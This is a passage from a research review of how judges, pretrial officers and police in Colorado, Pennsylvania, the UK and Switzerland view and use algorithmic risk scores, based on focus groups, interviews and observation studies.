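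Flynn withdrew the guidelines because of the allegations, without deciding who was right. He left judges free to consider any information they thought appropriate, so they could still consider a score. The new tool spread elsewhere. *Collaboration to Improve Pretrial Risk Assessment Earns National Recognition* (Kern, 2024), written for the University of Northern Colorado, where the tool's developers work, reports that most Colorado counties now use it. An online course, *CPAT-R Virtual Pretrial Risk Assessment Education & CPAT-R Training*, explains how the developers built and tested the tool and what it is not meant to do, which is much of what the focus groups had asked for.

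### What British judges would hand to AI

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held three focus groups with 12 United Kingdom judges for *Interacting with AI at Work*. Five sat on the Supreme Court, five on the High Court, one on the Court of Appeal and one in the County Court. The study concerned AI in judicial work generally, and the prepared questions did not mention risk scores. The judges had mostly used chatbots and software that summarises documents. Their answers show where some senior judges would draw the line between AI helping with a decision and making it, but they are not opinions about tools like the CPAT.

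The judges were happy to hand routine work to AI. They suggested it could deal with requests for more time, summarise huge bundles of documents and rewrite judgments for children. They could imagine it resolving many small claims outright, such as a £500 dispute over a used car. In appeals, where another court has already established the facts, one judge wanted AI to write up everything except the decision itself.

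The judges would not let AI find the facts at trial, since that may depend on who is telling the truth. County Court judges' work is largely fact-finding, and a judge who mostly hears such cases put it "very much on the human side of the boundary". Supreme Court justices wanted to keep writing their own judgments. Several judges thought the losing side needed to feel that a person had heard them. One judge could not see what role AI would have in deciding to send somebody to prison or take a child into care.

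The discussions came closest to risk scores when they turned to sentencing, where the judges were more open to AI than that last comment suggests. They thought AI could review a person's background and earlier cases and recommend a sentence, which would make sentences more consistent. One judge thought that for most minor offences "having a human involved is negative", because each judge's preferences affect the result. The Colorado defender made the same complaint about three judges, but no one in Colorado is reported to have gone nearly as far as this judge in the conclusion they drew from it.

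Their distrust of current systems came largely from trying them. One judge had asked a chatbot about a familiar point of law and got a plausible-sounding answer that included invented citations and was the opposite of the correct one. A judge can catch that mistake by looking up the case, but nobody can check a risk score by looking up whether a defendant will reoffend. The judges' experience with chatbots is therefore a poor guide to how they would treat a score.

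*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen based on the same discussions, reports a more basic objection from one judge, who argued that software working on a "predictive basis" was not reasoning in the way that reaching a judgment requires. The objection has some force for disputed points of law but less for bail, where the court has to predict what the defendant will do, with or without a formula.

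Some of the judges wanted better evidence than opinion. One imagined giving AI assistance to a random half of judges and comparing how often the two groups' decisions were appealed. Others doubted that this was practical, and one thought it would take "500 years to generate enough data". That may be true of appeals to the Supreme Court, but the design is far more realistic in bail courts because they hear so many cases.

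### Talking in front of colleagues

Focus groups are good at showing how people reason about their work. In *Qualitative Research*, an introduction to the method for medical researchers, Kitzinger (1995) points out that colleagues can challenge each other when what they claim to believe differs from what they do. Her example is a workmate who remembers the time a nurse or doctor took blood without a glove. A defence lawyer could similarly challenge a judge who claims to weigh every score carefully.

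For this reason Kitzinger wants reports to print some of the conversation between participants. Terranova and colleagues print only isolated quotations, as do Solovey and colleagues, so a reader can't tell whether the others in the room accepted or disputed the prosecutor's claim not to rely heavily on the score.

Participants may also hold back their views. Kitzinger describes a group in a care home where some residents kept interrupting to stop others from criticising the staff, and warns that junior employees are likely to be inhibited in front of senior ones. Smithson (2000), in *Using and analysing focus groups*, shows how one opinion can dominate a discussion. When a group of young men discussed paternity leave, one said "Well there again" and seemed about to disagree, but the others ignored him. Smithson also found that people deferred to anyone they regarded as an expert, such as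 the only parent in the room.

Colorado's mixed groups ran both risks. A public defender who thought that judges misused the scores might have had to say so to a judge who would soon hear one of her cases. Pretrial officers spoke with supervisors present. Terranova and colleagues saw the mixture of roles as an advantage, because disagreement can make people reconsider. The single-role groups in the sixth county offered some protection, but the published quotations give only the speaker's role, so readers cannot compare what defenders said with and without judges present. The groups that included judges and lawyers averaged between eight and nine people, which left each person at most about seven minutes to speak per hour.

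Group discussion can exaggerate criticism too. Kitzinger cites a study in which the partners of people with AIDS made more angry comments about doctors in groups than in individual interviews, perhaps because they encouraged one another's frustration. Similarly, some of the scepticism that officials voice about risk scores may come from spending an hour in a group complaining about an unpopular form.

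Judges have a further reason to stress their independence. Smithson treats a focus group as a kind of performance, in which people present opinions to the moderator and to each other. Judges are supposed to decide cases personally, and one of the British participants worried that AI could "undermine confidence if the public suspects we're just rubber-stamping a machine's answer". Judges therefore have reason to call a score a piece of information, and may sincerely believe it, whether they follow nearly every score or never look at one.

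The participants were also unusually willing to spend an hour on the subject. Officials who don't know that their court has a tool, like some of those interviewed for the Montreal account, are unlikely to answer an email asking for their views on it. The British group was even less typical of the people who decide bail. It included almost half of the 12-member Supreme Court but no magistrates, who make many of the first bail decisions in England and Wales. No police officers took part in either study.

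These focus groups do not measure how common each view is. Terranova and colleagues write that "many" participants did not give the tool priority and that the sex-offence example came up in "numerous" groups, but these words cannot be turned into percentages, and Kitzinger advises against trying. Terranova and colleagues recommend using their themes to design a survey of a large, representative sample.

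Kitzinger suggests that direct observation may work better than a focus group for studying how people carry out their roles in formal organisations. The Colorado researchers also visited all seven counties in the wider project, usually shadowing pretrial officers for a morning, and looked at how counties scored defendants and used the results in hearings. They noticed that agencies administered and scored the CPAT differently, but did not analyse these visits systematically or compare what officials did there with what they had said in the groups.

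## Focus groups and workshops with police officers

Police officers often see a risk score before any lawyer does. A custody sergeant deciding at night whether to detain someone has nobody present to challenge the decision.

Three worries could affect what the sergeant does next. He may not know what data the tool used or how it produced its result, a worry that groups including police have voiced fairly clearly. He may expect criticism if someone is harmed after he decided without the score or against it, though the evidence for this worry is indirect. He may also not know whether he or the man in the cell can challenge the recommendation, but the evidence for this worry comes mostly from people who are not police.

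### Who took part

The oldest of these discussions were part of a study of police algorithms in England and Wales by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank on defence and security. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, commissioned the study for a review of algorithmic bias. Babuta and Oswald reported on the first stage in *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing* (2019). They interviewed 13 representatives of law enforcement agencies and five academics and legal experts, and held two roundtables in London in July 2019. One was for 16 people from companies that sell technology to the police. The 27 people at the other were police, representatives of civil society groups and government departments, academics and legal experts. The police remarks quoted in the paper come from the interviews, so they show what officers told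 a researcher in private.

Some forces already used scores daily. In Avon and Somerset, neighbourhood officers could look up any registered offender's risk profile on their phones, and the software recalculated the profiles each day. One officer described the national picture as a "patchwork quilt".

RUSI's final report, *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales*, came out in early 2020. It drew on interviews, focus groups and roundtables, according to Research Live's *Data and AI rules needed for policing*. The three main obstacles it identified were a lack of evidence, poor data and too little expertise, according to Police Professional's *‘Ethical oversight needed’ for police data analytics* (2020). The Centre's own review then called on the Home Office to define who was responsible for what in national policing, which RUSI welcomed. National guidance on AI in policing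 has since appeared.

West Midlands Police held focus groups with officers who had used a score in a trial from October 2021 to May 2022, according to the office of the elected commissioner who oversees the force (West Midlands PCC, 2023). Offender managers, who supervise known offenders, had a dashboard that showed a score for each offender. It also showed a machine-learning forecast of whether that person would move on to more serious offences, or commit enough lesser ones to do more harm in total. The evaluation also included interviews and a survey of all the officers in the trial.

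For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held group discussions with members of the public, not police officers. Six participants gave their views on law enforcement, some in a small focus group and others in short interviews. FRA separately interviewed 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Only six of these interviews concerned law enforcement: one with a developer, two with users of a tool and three with experts.

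*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day UK workshop where 15 police, 11 representatives of the communities they police and four academics assessed 13 uses of AI. The workshop took place before March 2026, and the paper appeared that August. The organisers recruited mainly through the team behind the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme on racial disparities that affect Black people. They invited police who worked either on reducing those disparities or on innovation and AI.

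Participants worked in six groups in the morning and six different ones in the afternoon. For each use of AI, they had an information sheet with a real example, its aims and its known risks. Each group then filled in one worksheet, on which green meant low risk, amber meant use only in specific contexts with rigorous checks, and red meant "do not deploy". Nobody recorded the conversations, so that participants could speak freely.

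| Study | Place and date of fieldwork | Police taking part | Tool discussed | Had they used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babuta and Oswald | England and Wales, 2019 | 13 law enforcement interviewees; police among 27 people at a roundtable | Crime mapping and individual risk scores | Some forces had; unclear for individuals |
| West Midlands PCC | England, trial of 2021–22 | Officers in the trial | Offender score and forecast | Yes |
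| FRA | Five EU countries, 2024–25 | None in the group discussions | Detection of false complaints; prisoner risk | Two interviewees came from organisations that had |
| Jorgensen and colleagues | UK, before March 2026 | 15 of 30 participants | 13 uses of AI, including reoffending scores | Unclear |

### What data the tool used, and how

Officers have a practical reason to ask what went into a risk score, because they need to know whether it already accounts for what they know about a person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool puts a man's chance of violence at 20 percent and that a recent threat doubles the odds of violence. An officer knows that the man threatened his former partner last week. If the tool's data didn't include the threat, the officer should raise the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, which is a chance of about 33 percent. If the tool already counted the threat, the right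 figure is still 20 percent, and raising it would count the threat twice.

The mixed groups in Jorgensen and colleagues' workshop asked for this kind of information about several tools. They wanted "traceability" of the data in software that summarises incident reports. They were sceptical of dashboards that audit police decisions for bias, largely because it was unclear how the auditing would work. Neither tool scores individuals, so these responses are evidence that people want to know how police software works in general, but only indirect evidence about risk scores.

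The groups objected to reoffending scores because of what they knew about the data. One worksheet had the comment "bias issues are still baked into this". The tools learn from arrests or convictions, and if police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man who has done the same thing, the scores will reflect that. Participants made a similar complaint about maps that forecast where crime will happen, arguing that arrest data are a poor guide to where people suffer harm or feel unsafe.

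Some of the officers interviewed for RUSI in 2019 had the same worry. One told Babuta and Oswald that police stop and search young Black men more often than young white men, "purely down to human bias", and that this bias passes into the data and the results. Two others, interviewed together, gave a more forgiving explanation, that a force will find more crime in an area if it sends more officers there, whether or not those officers discriminate. Explaining where the data come from may therefore not persuade officers to trust a score, because some already know and object for that reason.

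Officers may want to know how the tool gets from the data to the score. Babuta and Oswald argue that a score is better understood as a description of a group, even if it looks like a forecast about one person. On this view, a score of 20 percent means that about 20 in 100 people with similar records went on to offend, but it does not show whether a particular man resembles those 20 or the other 80. They also warn that people who had no part in the assessment can misread a low score as meaning that no action is needed. A man with a low score may still need help with drinking or housing, and may get into trouble again if he loses that help.

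Finding out more about a tool can be difficult when a private company built it. The academics whom Babuta and Oswald interviewed said a force that buys an off-the-shelf product may have no access to the data used to train it. One police interviewee objected to the arrangement, asking, "Why are we outsourcing analysts?"

People who know a tool well can disagree about whether it processes personal data. One tool in FRA's study estimates whether a complaint to the police is false, mostly in reports of theft and burglary that might be insurance fraud. One expert said the organisation using it had done no assessments because it believed the system processed no personal data. Another expert thought it did. The system analyses reports written by police officers, so its input can include an officer's write-up of a foreign tourist's halting account of a theft.

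The UK has a standard format for publishing how a public body uses an algorithm, but police forces don't have to follow it, and Jorgensen and colleagues report that forces had published only two such records as of 2025. The UK officers interviewed by Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2023) in *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* saw the value of transparency for public trust but also had operational concerns. Explaining an algorithm to officials doesn't necessarily change their decisions. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), American judges decided much as before, even after extra training on the explanations.

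### Who takes the blame if somebody comes to harm

The published group discussions contain little direct evidence that officers fear criticism for going against a score, though such a fear would be understandable. Participants in the UK workshop talked a good deal about accountability, a related but different subject.

Accountability came up most clearly with tools that predict who will become a victim of domestic abuse. Participants wanted officers to "remain accountable for decisions made" and recorded a "fear of overreliance, lack of accountability on bias from police". Whoever wrote the second comment seems to have feared that officers would get too little blame, rather than too much, as an officer afraid of blame would. The writer may well have been a community representative, but each worksheet covers a whole group and doesn't identify who wrote what.

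Participants raised a more practical problem about AI-written incident reports. An officer who has to answer for what the software produced has to check it, and checking uses up the time the software was meant to save. The same problem applies to scores. A custody sergeant who will have to answer for a decision based on a score can either go through the record behind it or accept the score and hope it is right.

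Deciding without a risk score probably gets harder to defend as scores get easier to find. Before Avon and Somerset put its risk profiles on officers' phones, an officer who had not seen one could reasonably say there was no time to ask for it. That excuse is much weaker when the profile is a few taps away. This is an inference from how the app works, and officers are not on record as saying it.

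A force's public statements about its tool could affect officers' willingness to go against its score. Hampshire and Thames Valley Police have published a record of a newer domestic abuse tool, meant to replace the DASH questionnaire. They write that an officer cannot accurately assess the risk of future domestic harm without a tool's help. This claim about accuracy doesn't require officers to follow the result, but it could be used at an inquiry to criticise an officer who went against the tool and turned out to be wrong.

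When an officer is right to override a low risk score, police data may not show it. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that these data often leave out what officers did to prevent violence. Suppose a tool rates a woman's risk as low, but an officer doubts the score and finds her a place in a refuge, and her former partner never attacks her. The record shows a low score and no attack, so the score appears correct and the officer's intervention unnecessary.

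Some interview evidence suggests that officers are not especially afraid to disagree. "Officers often disagree with the algorithm," one interviewee told Babuta and Oswald. "I'd expect and welcome that challenge." The interviewee worried more about officers who stop challenging the algorithm, because by then they have set their professional judgement aside. But this interviewee was probably speaking as a manager, and a constable who has just released the wrong man might not expect the same support. Another interviewee spoke of a score getting "into the head" of an officer, which could happen even if nobody would criticise the officer for ignoring it.

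The developers and users FRA interviewed, in policing and other fields, described several safeguards, including making clear that the person using the system has final responsibility. As with other kinds of accountability, whether this leads officers to check the score or use it to deflect blame probably depends on what they expect to be held responsible for.

### Whether anyone may challenge the result

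The manager-like officer in RUSI's study clearly thought that colleagues could disagree with the algorithm. Babuta and Oswald add a legal reason for letting them do so, which is that a decision may be unfair, or in practice automated, if a tool restricts an officer's discretion too tightly. However, the published findings of these studies do not include any group of officers who said they did not know whether they could challenge a score. Some may well be unsure, particularly where a force has introduced a tool without saying what to do when it seems wrong, but there is very little evidence of this here.

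There is somewhat more evidence about people affected by the scores. FRA's law enforcement interviewees knew of no complaint procedure specific to these tools and said people would have to complain to the authorities in the usual way. One expert doubted that police tell people about the tools at all. Someone who reports a burglary and hears that the police are taking no further action may never learn that software marked the report as probably false.

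Members of the public who discussed this tool saw the problem. One participant from Spain asked how anyone who did not know the system existed was "going to know how to complain". Another suggested that the official letter about a complaint should include a link for making an appeal, and perhaps access to a lawyer who could explain the decision. These ideas are sensible, but they come from people who might receive such a letter and don't show what police officers think or know about appeals.

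In the UK workshop, participants came closest to addressing the question when they discussed software that transcribes or translates interviews with victims. They wanted the victim or witness to be able to stop the recording, restart it and go back, and they asked who "takes ownership" of checking that the transcript is correct. A victim can correct a transcript because she knows what she said, whereas a man with a high reoffending score can correct a wrong conviction on his record but not the forecast itself.

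### Objecting to a score and using one

The workshop's ratings show the clearest scepticism about risk scores in any of these discussions, although not every group got round to rating every tool.

| Use of AI | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's risk of reoffending | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 2 | 3 | 0 |
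| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mapping where crime will happen | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Reoffending scores were the only use of AI that every group giving a rating marked red. More groups chose amber than red for predicting victims. Jorgensen and colleagues write that participants rejected three uses outright, which is too strong for the other two.

The rejection of reoffending scores is still striking, because the organisers' instruction to think about racial bias can't fully explain it. That instruction might have made people hostile to anything that relies on arrest records. But it also applied to crime mapping and live facial recognition, which both have a long history of complaints about race, and every group that rated either tool chose amber. The information sheets may have played a part, since people read about each tool's known risks just before rating it. The order of the tools,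 which was the same for every group, may also have had an effect.

Jorgensen and colleagues interpret the result as an objection to the idea of scoring people at all. The comment that bias is baked in doesn't quite establish this, because its writer might accept a score built on better data. The writer of the other comment they quote asked whether such a tool could prevent reoffending, which supports their interpretation better. Greater accuracy would not answer that question, because even a perfect forecast would leave officers with the difficulty that pretrial staff in Colorado had when they used risk categories to plan supervision. Participants suggested asking instead what would help a person avoid reoffending, such as housing or a job.

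How far the police shared this view is uncertain. If the organisers spread officers evenly across the groups, the four groups that rated reoffending scores had about ten officers between them. Each group gave one rating, so an officer who would have chosen amber could have gone along with colleagues who chose red. Jorgensen and colleagues found that their mixed workshop was more accepting of AI than police professionals alone had been in a similar study in Scotland. In that study, researchers interviewed 40 people who worked for Police Scotland and found them averse to predictive risk assessment. The comparison suggests that the community representatives may not have persuaded the police to take this view.

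In FRA's interviews, people who had a tool in use were less worried. The developer and one of the two users knew of no particular risk to fundamental rights. The other user, whose organisation scored prisoners, mentioned possible bias but said that audits had found none. An expert told FRA that this system seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher scores. FRA interviewed only three developers and users, too few to tell whether experience had reassured them or whether organisations that like such tools are the ones that adopt them.

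Police in New Brunswick, Canada, have formally adopted the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA), a statistical tool for predicting whether a violent partner will reoffend. Yet according to *Risk Assessment and the ODARA*, earlier studies found that officers disagreed about how useful it was.

The officers in the West Midlands trial could discuss from experience how a score affects daily work. An offender manager who disagreed with the dashboard could name the person, recall what the score had missed and describe what she did next. The description of the trial's methods does not show whether she and her colleagues had any of the three worries. She also used the score less dramatically than the custody sergeant, to decide which offenders needed attention first. If she disagreed with a score, she could visit the offender anyway and look again the following week, while the sergeant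 has to decide that night whether to release his prisoner.

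## Interviews and observation in courts and police forces

In individual interviews for *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023), judges in Pennsylvania admitted that they never look at the risk score on their paperwork. A judge may not want to say this in front of colleagues in a focus group. Several were ashamed to have it on record, and others declined an interview because they knew so little about the tool.

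### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's account of courts where some people had not heard of their own tool is based on these interviews. Pruss reports 23 interviewees in her abstract but lists 22 in her methods section: 15 criminal court judges from five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission, the state agency that developed the tool. She does not date the interviews, but they fall between July 2020, when courts began using the tool, and June 2023, when she published her paper and the tool was still in place.

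The Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument awards points for age, gender, criminal record and type of offence. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, for example, and one over 49 gets none. The total, from 0 to 18, is an estimate of the risk of a new conviction within three years of leaving prison. But judges never see the total. If it is low or high, the form they receive at sentencing has the words "Additional Information" in a small box. If it is in between, the box has "NA".

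"Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background. The Commission hoped these reports would help judges find defendants who might suit an alternative to the usual sentence. So the score could change a sentence only if the judge noticed the box, ordered a report she would not otherwise have ordered, and then decided differently because of what it contained.

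Several judges had not noticed the box and asked Pruss to show them where it was. One had wondered whether the recommendation would arrive by email or as "a winter weather alert". Another did not believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Only two judges said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could recall a case where it had affected whether they ordered a report.

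Judges who knew about the tool saw little use for it. Each already ordered reports in every trial case, only in the more serious ones, or almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, the reports contain information a judge can get by talking to the defendant. Five judges called the tool "useless" or "worthless".

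Pruss traces all this to the organisations around the judges. What goes into a report, and how often judges order one, depends on the county, so a uniform statewide prompt conflicted with local practices. The tool had also been reduced to this prompt during a long political fight. A 2010 law required the Commission to produce a sentencing tool, and between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public statements about its plans, overwhelmingly negative. An earlier version would have shown judges the score and how it compared with other defendants' scores. The Commission removed both, which made the tool less objectionable but also less informative. The pandemic then derailed the training the Commission had planned for 2020. Judges may not pay close attention to training even when it takes place, since one had an education session running on a computer while talking to Pruss.

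She argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain the result, and her evidence is good. Judges mostly raised doubts about risk assessment late in the interview, when she probed for them. Four openly supported other risk tools, yet only one of the four regularly consulted this one. A self-described "cheerleader" for such tools preferred the one the county's probation officers already used, calling it "shinier and faster".

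The judges' doubts were similar to those in the Colorado focus groups. About half worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity. Others mentioned racial bias, or thought that experienced judges didn't need the tool. One said within ten seconds that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But all but two of the judges had some misconception about the tool, such as believing that it showed them a score, so many were probably objecting to something they had hardly looked at. Their objections may therefore not be why they ignored it.

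A desire to protect their discretion isn't a good explanation either, because most of the judges said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, which constrain a judge far more than a two-word entry in a box does.

Ignoring the box may have helped some defendants, because a report can take 60 days or longer and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence could spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep people waiting "because some computer program said so".

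Pruss contributes to local campaigns against this kind of technology, and she paid two consultants from a group that had testified against the tool to help shape her questions. That may have affected which concerns came up, but it can't explain the main finding, because the Commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. She also argues that states should abolish risk tools because they are expensive and change little, but that argument depends mostly on records from other states. The tool hides its score from judges, so it is a poor test of how they use scores.

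### Judges who chose when to cite a score

Judges in many pretrial hearings see a risk score. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges by video between July 2022 and July 2023, 44 percent of those assigned to such hearings in four large urban courts. He also observed one of the courts for 50 hours. He does not name the courts, so readers cannot check whether they still use the same tools, but new laws were about to end money bail in two of them.

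Time was short in all four courts. When Esthappan asked people who worked there how long a hearing lasted, the most common answer was five minutes, and in three of the courts defendants often had no lawyer. A judge he calls Brown said he liked to find out what had caused a high score before deciding whether he agreed with it. But he also said that scores were most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to go through the file. Both statements could be sincere, because a judge may think of himself as someone who checks scores and still accept them unchecked on a busy day.

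The law requires judges to impose the least restrictive conditions that still protect the public, and judges with a score in front of them still had to decide how to do both. Many rejected a score when it conflicted with their own view of how serious the charge was. Judge Garcia had dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. Several months after her interview, Esthappan watched her decide six cases within half an hour using a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant had a low score, but the charge involved an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition than usual. She interrupted the public defender's argument for release and ordered detention.

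Judge Miller's rule of thumb was to follow the tool when planning to release someone on a promise to return, because it would be more accurate than "your gut", and otherwise to be ready to depart from it. Taken literally, this is selective adherence, and the tool would never change who gets released.

Judges also worried about publicity, and in two of the four courts they had to win re-election. Judge Jones described the "worst nightmare" of releasing somebody who then hurts someone. In one court the judges had a "[local newspaper] rule", which meant not making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. Judges faced no comparable scrutiny for jailing a low-risk defendant. They could cite a score to defend a decision, and Judge Hall admitted doing so for one that a victim opposed.

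In most of the hearings Esthappan observed, the judge opened by announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and gave a moral assessment of the case.

Esthappan concludes that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The evidence for selectivity is strong, but his examples include lenient decisions as well as punitive ones. Garcia set aside a high score in the crack case, and Hall used a score to resist a victim who wanted someone locked up. Most of this evidence also concerns how judges explain their decisions, which only partly shows how they make them. A judge can cite a score that had no effect on her, or not mention one that changed her mind.

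### Why Pennsylvania was different

Pruss found judges who ignored a tool, and Esthappan found judges who used theirs when it suited them. Differences between the settings could easily explain this contrast.

| | Pennsylvania | Four large courts |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the case | Sentencing, after a plea or trial | Release, within days of arrest |
| What reaches the judge | Two words or "NA" on a form | A score that a pretrial officer presents at the hearing |
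| What it is meant to inform | Whether to order a report | Whether to release the defendant, and on what conditions |
| Judges' knowledge of the tool | Mostly poor | Enough to criticise particular items |
| Use that judges described | Almost none | Selective |

A risk score can help a pretrial judge who has five minutes and little information about the defendant. By sentencing, the judge knows more about the case, and the "Additional Information" box adds no facts. The box also doesn't protect judges from blame. A judge can tell a reporter that a defendant had a low score, but can't use the box to justify a decision because it appears for both the lowest-risk and the highest-risk defendants.

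A score may not influence judges even when they see it. In some Pennsylvania counties, the pre-sentence report already includes a much more detailed risk assessment. Judges there liked it but said these reports never "dramatically changed" their minds about a sentence.

Local relationships also affected how judges viewed the scores. The most sceptical judges in Esthappan's study worked in the court he calls South County, where they barely knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores. Judges had fewer doubts where these relationships were closer. Their opinions of a tool may therefore partly reflect their opinions of the colleagues who fill it in.

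### Police officers who feared missing a score

Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, studied a mid-sized English force, which he does not name, where the scores were much harder to overlook. Senior officers used them as a reference point in staffing meetings. The force had introduced the scores in 2016 and was still using them when he published in December 2022. He interviewed seven people in 2018, including a chief inspector, a neighbourhood sergeant and two offender managers.

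The software ranks every suspect and convicted offender in the force's database by multiplying two numbers:

total score = risk of reoffending × harm

The first number comes from a decision tree, which sorts people into groups through a series of questions about the timing, number and type of their offences over the past two years. The second, the harm score, adds up a fixed value for every offence in the person's career, such as 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. A man with 15 burglaries therefore scores 600. If his risk of reoffending were 0.1 (an invented value), his total would be 60 (600 × 0.1). A man with five burglaries and a risk of 0.3 would also get 60 (200 × 0.3), although he is three times as likely to offend again.

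Officers can tell these two men apart because the screen shows both numbers and a measure of how recent the harm is, and lets them open the case files. The chief inspector described a woman who had appeared on the force's most wanted list because she was one of more than 20 people police had arrested in a murder inquiry, though they had not charged her. Someone looked at the records behind her score and took her off the list.

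Scores also prompted officers to act. A chief inspector described a domestic incident that police had attended and treated as a quarrel between two brothers. The system later gave it a very high score, and a colleague looked into why. The history suggested that the young man who had made a threat might really stab his brother, so the force put stronger safeguards in place. If this account is right, ignoring the score would have been under-reliance.

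The chief inspector spoke explicitly about the fear of blame, which the police focus groups barely touched on. He dreaded a case in which the system had flagged a high risk, nobody had noticed, and someone asked afterwards, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" If officers examined a high score and found that it came from old offences, he was content, because "at least we looked at it and made that decision". He did not mention fearing criticism for overriding a score after considering it.

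Officers could not have followed up every high score anyway. Supporting one offender might take three to six months, and new names would reach the top of the list within a fortnight. The chief inspector concentrated on "maybe the top one or two" and chose them by instinct. The neighbourhood sergeant spent time on people whose drug use and petty offending worried residents but led to modest scores. A detective recalled a woman who had received threats by post before somebody stabbed her. The software had given little warning because there was no earlier offence to count.

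All seven interviewees were "power users", some of whom qualified because of their logged use of the software. The manager who coordinated its adoption introduced them to Marciniak. This selection makes them a poor guide to how the whole force felt. Officials in the focus groups asked for explanations of how scores work. These enthusiasts had an explanatory spreadsheet on the same platform, but they still knew only in general terms how the software calculated the scores. They trusted a score if it seemed plausible after they opened the file.

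### Scepticism about tools that officials did not have

Police Scotland's staff were far less keen, but they had no such tool. For *Beyond Use-Cases*, Kearney, Hron and colleagues (2024) spoke to 40 of them, in groups and individually, between July and September 2023: 15 operational officers, 9 desk-based or embedded officers, 11 civilian employees and 5 leaders. They asked participants to imagine how data science might succeed or fail in policing over the next five to ten years. Theirs is the Scottish study that Jorgensen and colleagues compared with their own mixed workshop.

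Hardly anyone in the sample wanted risk assessment tools. The few who were interested in prediction wanted help planning routes and allocating staff. Ignorance of data probably doesn't explain the lack of interest, because the sample over-represented people who worked with data.

Leaders were as sceptical of predictive technology as officers, but their reasons seem to have differed. Officers wanted to keep their professional judgement and feared formal or informal pressure to follow a computer's suggestion. Leaders worried about public consent. Kearney and colleagues quote one leader on this, who was talking about facial recognition and automation and said the force would not use anything that damaged public confidence.

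Officers had also thought about who would answer for a mistake. One asked "who's gonna get cited to court to explain?" and expected it to be the officers who had entered or used the data, or the managers who had approved the system, because developers are hard to hold to account. An officer who sees a score could reasonably fear blame both for relying on software that was wrong, as this officer did, and for missing what the software had flagged, as the English chief inspector did.

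The Scottish staff were sceptical largely because of past disappointments with half-finished computer systems and years of numerical targets for searches, arrests and speeding tickets. Their views are good evidence of how they would receive a new risk tool, but not of how they would use it. The nearest example of behaviour comes from one participant, who said the force had reduced its categories for assessing emergency calls from six to four. One of the new categories was too broad to capture urgency, so controllers overrode the system's assignments and set priorities within that category by hand.

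Police Scotland helped recruit the participants and could ask for changes before publication. Kearney and colleagues report that it requested minor amendments, none of which altered the findings. Given how critical those findings are, there is little sign that the force softened them.

In Switzerland, Simmler, Brunner and colleagues (2022) conducted 25 interviews for *Smart criminal justice* between April 2019 and February 2020. They spoke to 32 people, 21 from the police and 11 from the penal system, which carries out sentences. Another 23 people supplied information by email. Every canton they examined used at least one algorithm-based tool, but many of the tools were little more than digital checklists or simple automation. Three cantons used PRECOBS, which forecasts where burglaries will happen. Criminal courts and prosecutors' offices did not use intelligent algorithms.

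The interviews therefore provide no evidence about how Swiss judges respond to scores. The police and penal staff differed over how much the tools helped them, and Simmler and colleagues attribute the tools' spread to political expectations and the demand for efficiency. Officials may thus be using tools that others wanted them to have. Departments chose the interviewees, and 71 percent of them held leading positions, so the people with the least say over the tools were probably not interviewed.

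### Telling the public, and telling officers

Zilka and colleagues examined what police would be willing to publish about their algorithms. In February and March 2022 they interviewed ten people from UK police organisations and six from companies and consultancies. The British government was then piloting its standard format for publishing this information, which combines a short plain description of a tool with a longer technical one.

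Most interviewees thought publication worthwhile if the government designed the format carefully, partly because forces could learn from each other's mistakes instead of paying to repeat them. Their worries included the work involved and companies refusing to reveal their code. One feared that publication would bring more freedom of information requests, because it would alarm people without telling them enough to reassure them.

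Some interviewees thought offenders might exploit details of how an algorithm works. One said that a tool that predicts whether police can solve a crime may depend on only a few kinds of evidence, and a burglar who knew which ones could avoid leaving them. The same interviewee doubted that this would happen with domestic abuse, because those offenders are usually too emotional to plan that way.

Accuracy was a more awkward subject. One police interviewee remarked that "60% doesn't sound very good at all". The worry about how the figure sounds is fair, because an accuracy figure means little without the base rate. But 60 percent might also be poor accuracy for the tool, and if so, the officers who use it need to know that at least as much as the public does.

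Police forces do not always tell officers how a tool works. Some of the people Kearney and colleagues interviewed thought it better to show officers how a tool would make their lives easier than to explain its design. One operational officer described a "mysterious calculator" that determined how many officers each area should have. Neither the officer nor the divisional commander understood it, and the officer suspected that this was deliberate, because commanders who knew how it worked would have fought it.

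Police forces are not obliged to announce when they drop a tool. Zilka and colleagues note that many British police projects ended soon after testing, usually without a formal reason, and that it is often unclear which tools are still in use. British forces are known to have dropped PredPol, an American product that forecasts where and when crime will occur, after unsuccessful trials and public controversy.

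### Tools that also watch their users

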